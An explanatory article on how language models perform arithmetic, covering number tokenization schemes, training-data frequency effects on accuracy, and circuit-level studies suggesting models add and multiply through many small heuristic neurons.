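# How training-data frequency and number tokenization affect arithmetic in language models

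## How a language model reads and answers an arithmetic problem

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, including some arithmetic, and it will then complete "347 + 231 =" with 578 without having been programmed to add. Researchers disagree about how it gets the answer because of two findings. Models answer more accurately when the numbers in a problem are common in their training text, which suggests memorization. Their accuracy also depends on where the software that prepares the text splits long numbers into pieces, a step that doesn't exist in arithmetic on paper. Both findings involve how the model reads numbers and produces answers.

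### Tokens and the forward pass

A *tokenizer*, a fixed procedure that developers choose before training starts, first splits the text into *tokens*, each an entry in a finite vocabulary. According to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), each token has an identity number that picks out a vector (a long list of numbers) from a table. Only these vectors enter the network. Nothing in the identity number 
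indicates that the token 347 contains a 7 or is one less than 348, so the model can use such facts only if it learned them during training.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the sum 347 + 231 = 578 as its running example. Under *three-digit tokenization*, every string of one to three digits has its own token, so the problem is four input tokens (347, +, 231, =) and the answer is one output token (578). Under *single-digit tokenization*, every digit is its own token, so the problem is eight input tokens (3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =) and the answer is three output tokens (5, then 7, then 8).

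The model produces each output token in one *forward pass*, a single run of the network from input to prediction. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information between positions, so that the vector at "=" can come to depend on both *operands* (the numbers that go into the calculation), and then transforms the vector at each position. After the last layer, the network turns the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually the most likely one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Every token goes through the same number of layers, however hard the sum is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, lists 61 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for the larger model.

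With three-digit tokens, the network has to compute the hundreds, tens and units of 347 + 231 = 578 in one pass. With single-digit tokens it has three passes, and the second already has the 5 in its input. The first pass is still not trivial, because the model writes from the left, while column addition on paper starts from the right. To write the 5 reliably, the model has to take into account that 47 + 31 is less than 100. In 347 + 261, the first digit is 6 because 47 + 61 is more than 100.

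Training uses the same forward pass. The training text supplies the true next token, and the *loss* measures how badly the model predicted it. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true token. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Baeumel and colleagues hold that, because the loss scores one output token at a time, the choice of output tokens partly defines the task the model learns.

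A model that writes out its working makes many more passes through the network before it answers. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of that year's leading models on bare calculations. With little or no written reasoning, the models were excellent at addition and very poor at multiplication and division. With reasoning they improved greatly, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Most research on the mechanism looks at answers that the model gives at once, because working of that length, or a call to a calculator, hides what the network can do by itself.

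### Where the pieces of a number come from

*Byte pair encoding*, or BPE, is the most widely used method for building a tokenizer's vocabulary, according to *TokEval* (Meister, 2026). As *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) explains, BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters and finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. It merges that pair into a new token, rewrites the sample using that token, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose beforehand. To split new text into tokens, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

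BPE merges digits according to how often they appear together, without regard to their numerical value. As a result, the vocabulary of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a single token for 710 but not for 711, which is split into pieces. To create the token 710, BPE first had to merge two of its digits, then merge the result with the third. That second merge could happen only if the pair became the most frequent in the sample, where it competed with English word fragments, before the vocabulary was full. Singh and Strouse found a few regularities in which numbers have tokens, such as nearly all multiples of ten, but no clear structure. Because of the gaps, two four-digit numbers may be split in different places. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, has single tokens for 819 of the integers from 0 to 999.

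In a vocabulary of this kind, a common number tends to be one token and a rare number several, so a model may do better on common numbers because it saw them more often in training, because each is a single token, or both. Meister reports a finding by Lesci and colleagues that giving a string its own token can raise the probability a model assigns to it by up to 17 times, compared with splitting it into two tokens. The finding concerns strings in general rather than numbers specifically, but it is reason enough to distinguish the two explanations.

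Developers have mostly stopped using raw BPE for numbers. They now add a step called *pre-tokenization*, in which fixed rules split the text first and BPE may merge only within the resulting parts. Some rules split every number into single digits, while others allow groups of up to three. The rule in GPT-4o's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123|456|7, as *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) explains. Such a cap limits what BPE can merge but does not guarantee that every three-digit string gets a token. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of 123 being split into 1 and 23 because the vocabulary lacks a token for it. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 does have a token for every string of one to three digits, which makes 1,110 tokens because strings with leading zeros, such as 080, are distinct from those without, such as 80.

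A number whose length is not a multiple of three can break in two ways. Cut from the left, 8302080 gives 830|208|0. Cut from the right, it gives 8|302|080, which is where a person would put the commas. (Typing the commas in fact forces this cut, because the left-to-right rule starts afresh after each one.) The right-hand cut keeps place value fixed: the last token always counts units, the one before it thousands, the one before that millions. Under the left-hand cut the value of a token depends on how long the whole number is. In a number of *n* digits the first token counts multiples of 10 to the power *n* − 3, so 830 here stands for 830 × 10,000, while in an eight-digit number the same opening token would stand for 830 × 100,000. Add 3529456 to 8302080 and the answer, 11831536, has eight digits. From the left the sum reads

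830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

and from the right

8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536.

In the upper line, none of the answer's tokens line up with the tokens they would share a column with on paper. Singh and Strouse found that this misalignment lowers accuracy.

Developers sometimes cut numbers from the left partly because it is simpler. Software scans text from left to right, and to cut from the right it must first find where the number ends. The developers of Trinity Large, an American model, chose the right-hand cut to help with arithmetic. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that their first version of the rule could take minutes to process a single sample with very long strings of digits, so they replaced it with a three-stage procedure that first caps each run at 510 digits.

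### Which models use which scheme

Anyone can check how an open model splits numbers by looking at its published tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues inspected the vocabulary files of about twenty model families. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds two recent ones, Alibaba's Qwen3, which receives numbers mostly digit by digit, and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, which receives them mainly in groups of three digits. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), confirm that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has a token for every number of one to three digits. The docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a third-party library, lists the same vocabulary for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 through GPT-5.6. It does not list a vocabulary for the GPT-6 models.

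Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its current Claude models, so outsiders have to infer it. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, did this with the token counts that Anthropic's interface returns. He sent the words "I ate" followed by the start of a forty-digit number, adding one digit at a time. The count went up at the 1st, 4th, 7th digit and so on to the 40th, which fits well with three digits to a token. It is less certain whether the digits are grouped from the left or from the right, because both would produce exactly the same counts, and Desyatirikov allows for a segmentation that shifts as the string grows. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives some support for grouping from the left, because its reverse-engineered version of the Claude rule produces the same digit groups as GPT-4o's, which start from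 the left.

| Scheme | Models of 2025 and 2026 | Older models (history) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE without a digit rule | – | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Pythia, Gopher, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo | Singh and Strouse; Altıntaş and colleagues; Baeumel and colleagues |
| One digit per token | Qwen3, Gemma 3 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral (2023), Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 | Altıntaş and colleagues; Baeumel and colleagues; Singh and Strouse |
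| Threes from the left | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, gpt-oss, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 (inferred) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 | docs.rs; Dutulescu and colleagues; Desyatirikov; Altıntaş and colleagues |
| Threes from the right | Trinity Large | – | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Several digits per token, direction unstated | Olmo 3, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4 | OLMo 2, Phi-4 | *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*; Baeumel and colleagues; *DeepSeek-V4* |

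DeepSeek-V4's place in the last row is an inference. The only tokenizer detail in its report is that it keeps DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer with a few additions, and DeepSeek-R1, which Baeumel and colleagues inspected, is descended from V3. The table has a column for older models because much of the evidence on how models calculate comes from them. Results about GPT-J, for example, come from a model whose vocabulary has single tokens for some numbers but not others.

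### Recall, heuristic, algorithm

Most of the argument about mechanism depends on three terms that people use loosely. The clearest way to distinguish them is by what each mechanism would have to store and how it would handle a problem the model has never seen.

*Recall* means answering by retrieving a stored problem together with its answer. A model that worked by recall alone would need a separate entry for each problem it could answer, and there are 500,500 ways to add two whole numbers, zero included, so that the sum stays below 1,000. On a new problem, it could at best retrieve the answer to a similar one, such as 579 for 347 + 232, which would be close but wrong.

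A *heuristic* is a rule that responds to one pattern in the numbers and favours the answers that fit it, but does not determine the answer by itself. Suppose the problem is 347 + 231. One rule responds to an operand in the 340s and another in the 230s, and favours sums from 570 to 588. A second rule responds to the final digits 7 and 1 and favours sums that end in 8, which leaves 578 and 588. A third rule, for operands below 350 and below 235, favours sums under 584, so only 578 fits all three. A model that works this way stores a collection of patterns, which is far smaller than a list of problems. It can get a new problem right because the patterns in it may be familiar even if the problem is not. But the collection has gaps, and the model can go wrong where a rule is missing or two rules favour different answers. There is no reason to expect these errors to follow the steps of a calculation.

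An *algorithm* is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of its kind. Column addition is the standard example. At each place, it adds the two digits and any carry from the place to the right, writes the last digit of the result, and carries a 1 if the result is 10 or more. It requires storing only the sums of a hundred pairs of digits, each with and without a carry, and the instruction to repeat, and it works equally well on new problems. Kreitner and colleagues require such a procedure to be correct over the entire range of numbers for which it is defined. The limit to a defined range matters because a network with a fixed number of layers may well add correctly only up to some length. An algorithm with a faulty step should fail in the same way on every problem that needs that step.

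Recall, algorithms and heuristics are not mutually exclusive. A schoolchild can recall 7 × 8, work out 347 × 231 in columns, and reject an answer that ends in the wrong digit. A model might likewise recall 25 × 4 and compute 347 + 231, and column addition itself relies on remembered facts about single digits. The distinction between heuristics and algorithms can also blur, because a set of heuristics that covered every case would always give the right answer and would differ from an algorithm only in its parts.

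Testing a model on new problems can rule out some explanations of how it gets its answers, but rarely all but one. Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks on three-digit addition and kept 500 sums out of the training data. Their best networks with single-digit tokens, which wrote the units digit first, answered all 500 correctly. They couldn't have retrieved those exact problems from training, but they could have used heuristics. Training drew millions of examples from the remaining half-million sums, which included close neighbours of every withheld sum.

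### Looking inside the network and counting in its training text

Researchers also study the model's internals. A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components that carries out a given task, such as handling the tens digit in addition. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the model's internal activity. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on the activity at the "=" sign to see which digits of the answer were already present. As they point out, a probe's failure to decode information does not show that the information is absent. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses that information, so researchers test this with *ablation*, in which they switch off a component and see what the model can no longer do.

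*Term frequency* is how often a number, or a set of numbers close together, occurs in a model's training text. Outsiders usually cannot count it because most developers keep that text private. The DeepSeek-V4 report, for example, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematical content, code, web pages and long documents, but this doesn't show whether 23 appears more often than 27. *Benford's Curse* (2025) infers from the tendency of real-world figures to begin with small digits that number tokens in training data probably have a long tail of rare ones. This describes the rough shape of the distribution, but for actual counts researchers depend on the few models whose developers published the training text, such as the OLMo models, and GPT-J and Pythia, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. None of these was among the strongest models of its day.

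There are three competing explanations for what these counts and tools have shown. In the recall account, the model retrieves stored problems with their answers, and it does better on common numbers because those problems appeared more often in its training data. In the *bag of heuristics* account, many independent rules each add a little weight to the answers that fit a particular pattern, and the model outputs the answer with the most weight. In the structured computation account, the network has organized parts that compute the digits or the value of the result, and it uses the same parts for rare and common numbers.

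## The case for recall: accuracy follows how often numbers appear in the training data

Column multiplication takes the same steps for 23 × 18 as for 24 × 18. Someone who has learned it will do about equally well with 23 and 24, averaged over many second operands, regardless of which number appears more often in books. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) apply the same standard to language models in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They argue that if a model does much better with the more common number, its answers depend on the text it was trained on, and a high score on an arithmetic test is weak evidence that it can reason about numbers.

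McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) raise a similar suspicion in *Embers of Autoregression*, using birthdays as an example. A date of birth can't be worked out from a person's name, so a model can give it reliably only if it appeared in the training data. They asked GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures, and it was right for 99% of the people who appear most often in web text and 23% of those who appear least often. Arithmetic answers can be worked out by a rule, but training does not guarantee that a model learns the rule. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that when a model does better on common inputs, it may be relying at least partly on memorized pairs of questions and answers, as it must for birthdays. Neither group claims that models calculate by recall alone.

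### Counting numbers in the Pile

Razeghi and colleagues tested three models from EleutherAI, a research group. The largest, GPT-J-6B, has six billion parameters (weights), and the two GPT-Neo models have 1.3 and 2.7 billion. All three were trained on the Pile, 800 gigabytes of English documents from 22 academic and other professional sources. The researchers split this text at the spaces and counted every integer of fewer than seven digits. They also counted how often terms occurred together within a window of five words.

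For 23 × 18 = 414, this means counting how often 23 occurs, how often 23 and 18 occur close together, and how often 23 and 414 do. The order of the two numbers and the subject of the text don't matter, so "18 of the 23 players" adds as much to the count for 23 and 18 as a line from a multiplication table.

The first operand ranged over the numbers below 100 and the second from 1 to 50, giving 5,000 problems for each operation. The researchers put 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples, known as *shots*, before a prompt such as "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:". They averaged the results over five random choices of examples. Even the less common operands occur millions of times in the Pile, yet GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication differed by more than 20 points between problems with 23 and problems with 24.

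To summarize such differences, Razeghi and colleagues defined the *performance gap*. They rank the terms by frequency, then subtract the average accuracy on the bottom tenth from the average accuracy on the top tenth:

Δ = Acc(most frequent 10%) − Acc(least frequent 10%)

Take an invented case with twenty first operands, so that a tenth is two numbers. Say the commonest are 10, with 40 million occurrences, and 12, with 35 million, and the model gets 46 and 42 of their fifty problems right. The rarest are 87, with 3 million, and 79, with 2 million, and it gets 9 and 7 right. Then

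Δ = (46 + 42)/100 − (9 + 7)/100 = 88% − 16% = 72 points.

The sixteen numbers in between don't affect the gap, and the counts only determine the ranking, so doubling every count would leave the gap at 72. The researchers ranked pairs of numbers, such as 23 and 414, in the same way.

They also ran a harder version, replacing "times" or "plus" with # so that the model had to infer the operation from the solved examples. GPT-J's results with two and sixteen examples were as follows.

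| Problem | Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by first operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication written # | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
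| Multiplication written # | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition written # | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition written # | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

The 77.6-point gap in multiplication means that GPT-J got at least 77.6% of problems right when the first operand was among the most common tenth, and at most 22.4% when it was among the rarest. Its overall accuracy of 35.9% doesn't represent either group. The gap in addition is much smaller, but a model that could add competently would have no gap.

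In every row, the gap is largest when the researchers counted how often the first operand appeared together with the answer. The recall account predicts this, because a model must have stored the answer along with the problem to recall it. A model could have learned 23 × 18 = 414, for example, from text in which 23 and 414 appear within five words of each other. However, rare answers also tend to be large numbers, and Razeghi and colleagues state that they make no causal claim.

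In most of their tasks, the gap grew as they added solved examples. They take this as a further sign that the examples steer the model towards patterns in its training text. But some of the growth follows mathematically from the rise in overall accuracy. A model that gets 3.1% of all problems right cannot get more than 31% right in any one tenth of them, so the gap cannot be large until accuracy rises. The gap did not grow in this way for ordinary multiplication, where accuracy was already well above 3.1%.

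Razeghi and colleagues expected conversions between units of time to be easier than two-digit multiplication, since each conversion always uses the same multiplier, such as 60 for hours to minutes or 12 for years to months. They ranked these problems by how often the number and the unit occur together. With sixteen examples in the prompt, GPT-J converted minutes to seconds with 58.4% accuracy and years to months with 56.7% accuracy. The gaps in accuracy between the most and least frequent problems were 82.7 and 58.7 points, respectively.

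Converting decades to years was the exception. With two examples, GPT-J was right 76.5% of the time and the gap between common and rare numbers was 38.8 points, but with eight examples it was right 99.6% of the time and the gap was zero. A model can do this conversion by writing a 0 after the number. Razeghi and colleagues think GPT-J probably generalized because the task is so simple, though they say they may have counted the wrong statistic. If GPT-J did generalize, it could apply an easy enough rule to common and rare numbers alike, and the gap on other tasks depends on their difficulty as well as on the training text.

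The two smaller models were less accurate than GPT-J, and most of their correct answers involved frequent numbers. Their accuracy gaps between frequent and rare numbers were also much smaller than GPT-J's, but they got so few answers right that large gaps were hardly possible.

The developers of GPT-3 had argued against recall before this study appeared. They pointed out that phrases of the form "NUM1 + NUM2 =" are scarce in its training text, and concluded that the model probably did not succeed at arithmetic by memorizing. Razeghi and colleagues reply that accuracy is higher even with much looser overlap, such as when a single number in the problem appears often. This is a good reason to doubt that removing exact matches makes a test fair, but it supports the recall account less well, because a model has few exact problems to retrieve if they are scarce. Razeghi and colleagues mention one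 way around this, which is Zhang and colleagues' finding that the training examples a model memorizes tend to strongly influence its predictions for similar cases. A stored 23 × 20 might therefore affect the answer to 23 × 18.

### The gap over the course of training

Razeghi and colleagues looked only at finished models. To find out when the gap appears during training, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used Pythia, a set of models they had built for questions of this kind. Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers saved 154 copies, or *checkpoints*, of every model during training. For each checkpoint they tested, they could therefore count how often a number had occurred in the text the model had been trained on so far.

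The problems were nearly the same as before, with first operands from 0 to 99 and second operands from 1 to 50. They used the versions of the models trained on a copy of the Pile from which they had removed near-duplicate documents. With four solved examples, the multiplication gap, in points and by first operand, developed like this:

| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
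|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after step 65,000, when models of 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to do better on frequent terms. Their description also covers a trivia test, and the change looks more gradual in their multiplication results. The largest model already had a gap of 29 points between frequent and rare numbers at step 39,000, and 47 points at step 65,000. The two smaller models in the table never developed much of a gap. They also found that models below 1 billion parameters could hardly do the arithmetic, even late in training and with sixteen examples, however common the numbers were.

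These results make it hard to dismiss the GPT-J finding as a quirk of one model or training run, because the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers also appears in models with a different training history, and it widens as they train on more data. The recall account can explain the widening. If a model must see a problem many times before it can retrieve the answer, it will reach that point sooner for common numbers. But a model that was learning rules from examples might also master the common cases first. Seeing whether accuracy on rare numbers eventually catches up would help distinguish the two accounts, but training stopped too soon to find out. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the gap did level off at about 66 points over the last 26,000 steps.

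### Common functions and common answers

A model's training text can favour some problems over others in ways that have nothing to do with the operands. McCoy and colleagues separate the frequency of the task from the probability of the answer, and start from a piece of probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

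When a task has a single right answer, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so how common an output is in general should not matter. In practice a network's estimates are imperfect, so several outputs remain possible and the more common ones have an advantage. Suppose a list has 29 items, and a model's estimate of the first factor favours 29 over 30 by five to three. If 30 is three times as common in text as 29, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 for 29 and 3 × 3 = 9 for 30, so 30 wins. GPT-4 answered 30 when McCoy and colleagues asked it to count 29 letters. The formula describes the problem a network is trained to solve, and McCoy and colleagues do not suggest that the network works out the two factors separately.

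*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats an earlier counting test with five models. Models had to count the words in lists of 1 to 100 words, with thirty lists of each length. The researchers estimated how common each number is from C4, a public collection of web text. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are common. For GPT-4, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the right answer and 0.70 with the length of the list. For Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Frequency had the closer correlation in every model except Llama 3.

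Short lists are easier to count and small numbers are more common, so correlations cannot fully separate the effect of list length from that of number frequency. In their 2023 work, McCoy and colleagues therefore compared lists whose lengths were numbers at least twice as common as their near neighbours with lists one or two items longer or shorter. The average length was the same in both groups, but the models were still much more accurate when the right answer was a common number.

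To test the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared two functions that each require multiplying by a simple fraction and then adding. The first, (9/5)x + 32, converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears all over the web as paired temperatures. The second, (7/5)x + 31, has no particular use. On whole numbers from 0 to 999, GPT-4 got 33% right with the first function and 0% with the second. Given 328, for example, it correctly returned 622.4 for the first, but for the second it returned 457.6 instead of 490.2. Because the first function might have had more common answers, they ran another version in which both functions had the same answers. GPT-4 then scored 44% and 0%, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

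In the 2024 version, Claude 3 also did significantly better on the common function. Llama 3 did only slightly better, by a margin that could be chance, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both.

To test whether the models had memorized a table of temperatures, McCoy and colleagues used only inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the Celsius and Fahrenheit pairs in a sample of web text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did much better on these inputs when the prompt mentioned that the function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 could convert 731 to 1347.8, a pair it is unlikely to have seen often. McCoy and colleagues think this suggests a general ability that the models could use only in a familiar setting, although they cannot rule out memorization, because the models were trained on so much text. Adding a bland sentence with no information about temperature also helped,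 so part of the improvement had nothing to do with Celsius.

The advantage of the common function supports recall more than the other results do, but even there the temperature test suggests that the models had stored something more general than pairs of numbers. A model with no stored problems would also produce the counting result if it counted unreliably and fell back on common numbers when unsure. McCoy and colleagues found that how common the input was made little difference in most of their tasks. They did not vary the frequency of operands in arithmetic themselves, and cite Razeghi and colleagues for that.

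### Too many small digits

The same preference for common output is visible in single digits. In many collections of real figures, such as populations or company accounts, a number starts with the digit *d* with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Under *Benford's law*, 1 is the first digit of 30.1% of numbers and 9 is the first digit of 4.6%. Shao, Lu and Yang asked in *Benford's Curse* whether language models pick up this imbalance. They first counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, the 22.4-terabyte collection the Allen Institute used to train OLMo 2, and found a pronounced skew towards small digits that closely matched the law.

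They then compiled seven kinds of mathematics problem, with over a thousand examples of each, so that the digits 0 to 9 were equally common in the correct answers. The problems included addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, roots and linear equations. An unbiased model would write each digit about 10% of the time. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and there were too few 8s and 9s. The other open models they tested also wrote too many small digits.

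The imbalance was stronger in the mistakes. For each wrong answer, the researchers found the first digit that differed from the correct one and recorded what the model had written there. In Mistral-7B, the distribution of those digits was close to Benford's law. The researchers could not do this for OLMo or Llama 3.1 because those models' tokens hold several digits. They therefore found the error pattern only in models that were not trained on the text they had counted. However, the skew is so widespread in real figures that it is probably similar in any large collection of web text.

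One of their tests involves hardly any arithmetic. They asked Llama 3.1 to double the last number in a list and checked whether it picked the right number. When a list ended in 1.81, 8.26, it picked 1.81 instead of 8.26. It was considerably more accurate when the last number began with a small digit.

Shao, Lu and Yang traced the preference for small digits inside the models by scoring individual *neurons*, the small units that each layer uses to transform the vector at a position. A neuron's score for a digit depends on how high that digit ranks among all tokens based on the neuron's output alone. The scores, summed over the whole model, had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the OLMo text. The preference arose mostly in the last layers, where the probability of a 1 rose faster than that of a 3 or a 6 even when the probabilities started out equal.

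They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons most selective for the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. Four models wrote fewer 1s on four kinds of problem. On roots, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's answers fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Some mistakes also disappeared. One model had correctly reduced an equation to 366k = 5856 but then written k = 161. Without those neurons, it wrote the correct answer, 16.

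Such repairs were rare, between 0.18% and 5.05% of all problems, and overall accuracy changed by −1.42 to +1.34 points. With Qwen2.5-7B on roots, the intervention corrected 4.96% of the answers but accuracy fell by 0.80 points, so it must have turned nearly 6% from right to wrong. *Benford's Curse* presents the repairs as evidence that the preference causes errors, which is fair for a small number of errors. The researchers do not claim to have shown that digit frequencies in the training text cause the preference, which would take an experiment that changes the training text. Even if those frequencies do cause it, a model that prefers to write 1 has not recalled a problem from that text. The finding concerns what a model writes when its calculation has gone wrong, and does not explain how it gets correct answers.

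### Newer models

Unlike the models above, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, wrote out a long hidden chain of working before it answered. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of o1 some of their earlier tests, but not counting. The earlier difference between the two linear functions disappeared, with o1 scoring about equally well on the common one and the rare one and using about the same number of tokens on each.

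That might only mean that the functions had become too easy, so they made two of the other tasks harder. o1 sorted words that all began with *i* substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order, which is far rarer in text. On simple ciphers, it decoded 92% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 47% when it was an unlikely string of words. The effect of frequency had become smaller, but it reappeared wherever o1 still made mistakes.

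Two-digit arithmetic is now a poor test of whether frequency affects accuracy, at least when models write out their working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 97.7% to 99.6% on two-digit operands, and lower accuracies at four and six digits. Even if every error fell on the rarest tenth of the numbers, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers could not exceed 23 points at 97.7% or 4 points at 99.6%, so a gap as large as GPT-J's 77.6 points is impossible at these accuracies, whatever the mechanism.

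Accuracy still depends heavily on how a problem is written. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a median accuracy across thirteen models of 87.4% on problems in digits, 36.4% on problems in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Arithmetic in Italian words is presumably rare in training text, so a recall account would predict roughly this order. But these figures come without a count of how often each format occurs, and a model that calculates well could still have trouble reading Italian number words.

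Other recent work takes the effect as established. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the scarcity of long numbers in training text among the causes of weak arithmetic, citing a 2023 study by Srivastava and colleagues. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which accompanies a set of tools for training models on invented facts, treats frequency as a variable that must be controlled for when comparing numerical answers.

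Accuracy could still differ widely between common and rare numbers in multiplication without written working. Kreitner and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 were very poor at this task, and the models' many errors might fall mainly on rare numbers. Checking this would require repeating the GPT-J test with longer operands on a model whose training text is public, such as an OLMo model.

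## The case for heuristics: many small rules that add up to an answer

GPT-J multiplies more accurately when the numbers are common in its training data, but accuracy doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model. They wanted to know whether these models learn a robust procedure or memorize their training data, and concluded that the models do neither. Most of the detail comes from the smaller Llama.

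### Finding the parts that subtract

Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. Llama 3 uses three-digit tokens, so it has to produce 158 in a single forward pass. The researchers used operands from 0 to 300 and put no solved examples in the prompt. They kept only problems the model got right. For each of the four operations, they used 100 problems to find the circuit and another 100 to check it.

To find the circuit they used *activation patching*. They first ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced the output of one component with what that component had produced for 21 + 17. If the component matters, 158 should become less likely or 38 more likely. They measured the effect as

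E = ½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the same probability after it. If a replacement cuts the probability of 158 from 80% to 40% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 3%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5.

The components were *attention heads*, which move information between positions, and *MLP layers* (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transform the vector at each position. Only six heads each mattered for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three of these heads served all four operations, with one copying the first operand to the "=" sign, one the operator and one the second operand. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, a probe could extract the right answer at the "=" sign, but not with high accuracy at any other position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network therefore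 seem to produce the answer.

To check the circuit, the researchers replaced every component outside it with that component's average activity over all the arithmetic problems. They then looked at the right answer's *logit*, the score that the network gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. NL is this logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 when the model answers correctly. The *faithfulness* of the circuit is

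F = (NL of circuit − NL of nothing) / (NL of whole model − NL of nothing)

where "nothing" is a model in which every component outputs only its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average over the four operations. This does not mean that 96% of the answers stayed correct, because a model whose right answer has a logit just below the highest one still writes something else.

This circuit also contained every MLP layer in full. To narrow it down, the researchers patched the neurons in the later MLP layers one at a time and ranked them by average effect. They found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation.

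### What the neurons respond to

A neuron activates when its input matches a certain pattern, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running result. This vector raises the logits of some tokens more than others. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of each important neuron for every pair of operands, and many of the plots had a recognizable shape. One neuron in layer 24, for example, was highly active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range.

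Suppose that two other rules also apply to 226 − 68, one for answers that end in 8 and one for answers from 140 to 165. The first range and the final 8 leave 158, 168 and 178, and the second range leaves only 158. The neurons add to the logits rather than eliminating candidates, and the number with the highest total becomes the most likely answer. If each of the three rules adds one unit to every number that fits it, 158 gets three units, while 18 other numbers, such as 148, 155 and 168, get two. One unit of logit multiplies a token's probability relative to the others by about 2.7, so 158 has only a small lead over each of them. With ten such neurons behind each rule, 158 would lead each of them by ten units, or a factor of about 22,000, even though each neuron adds only one unit.

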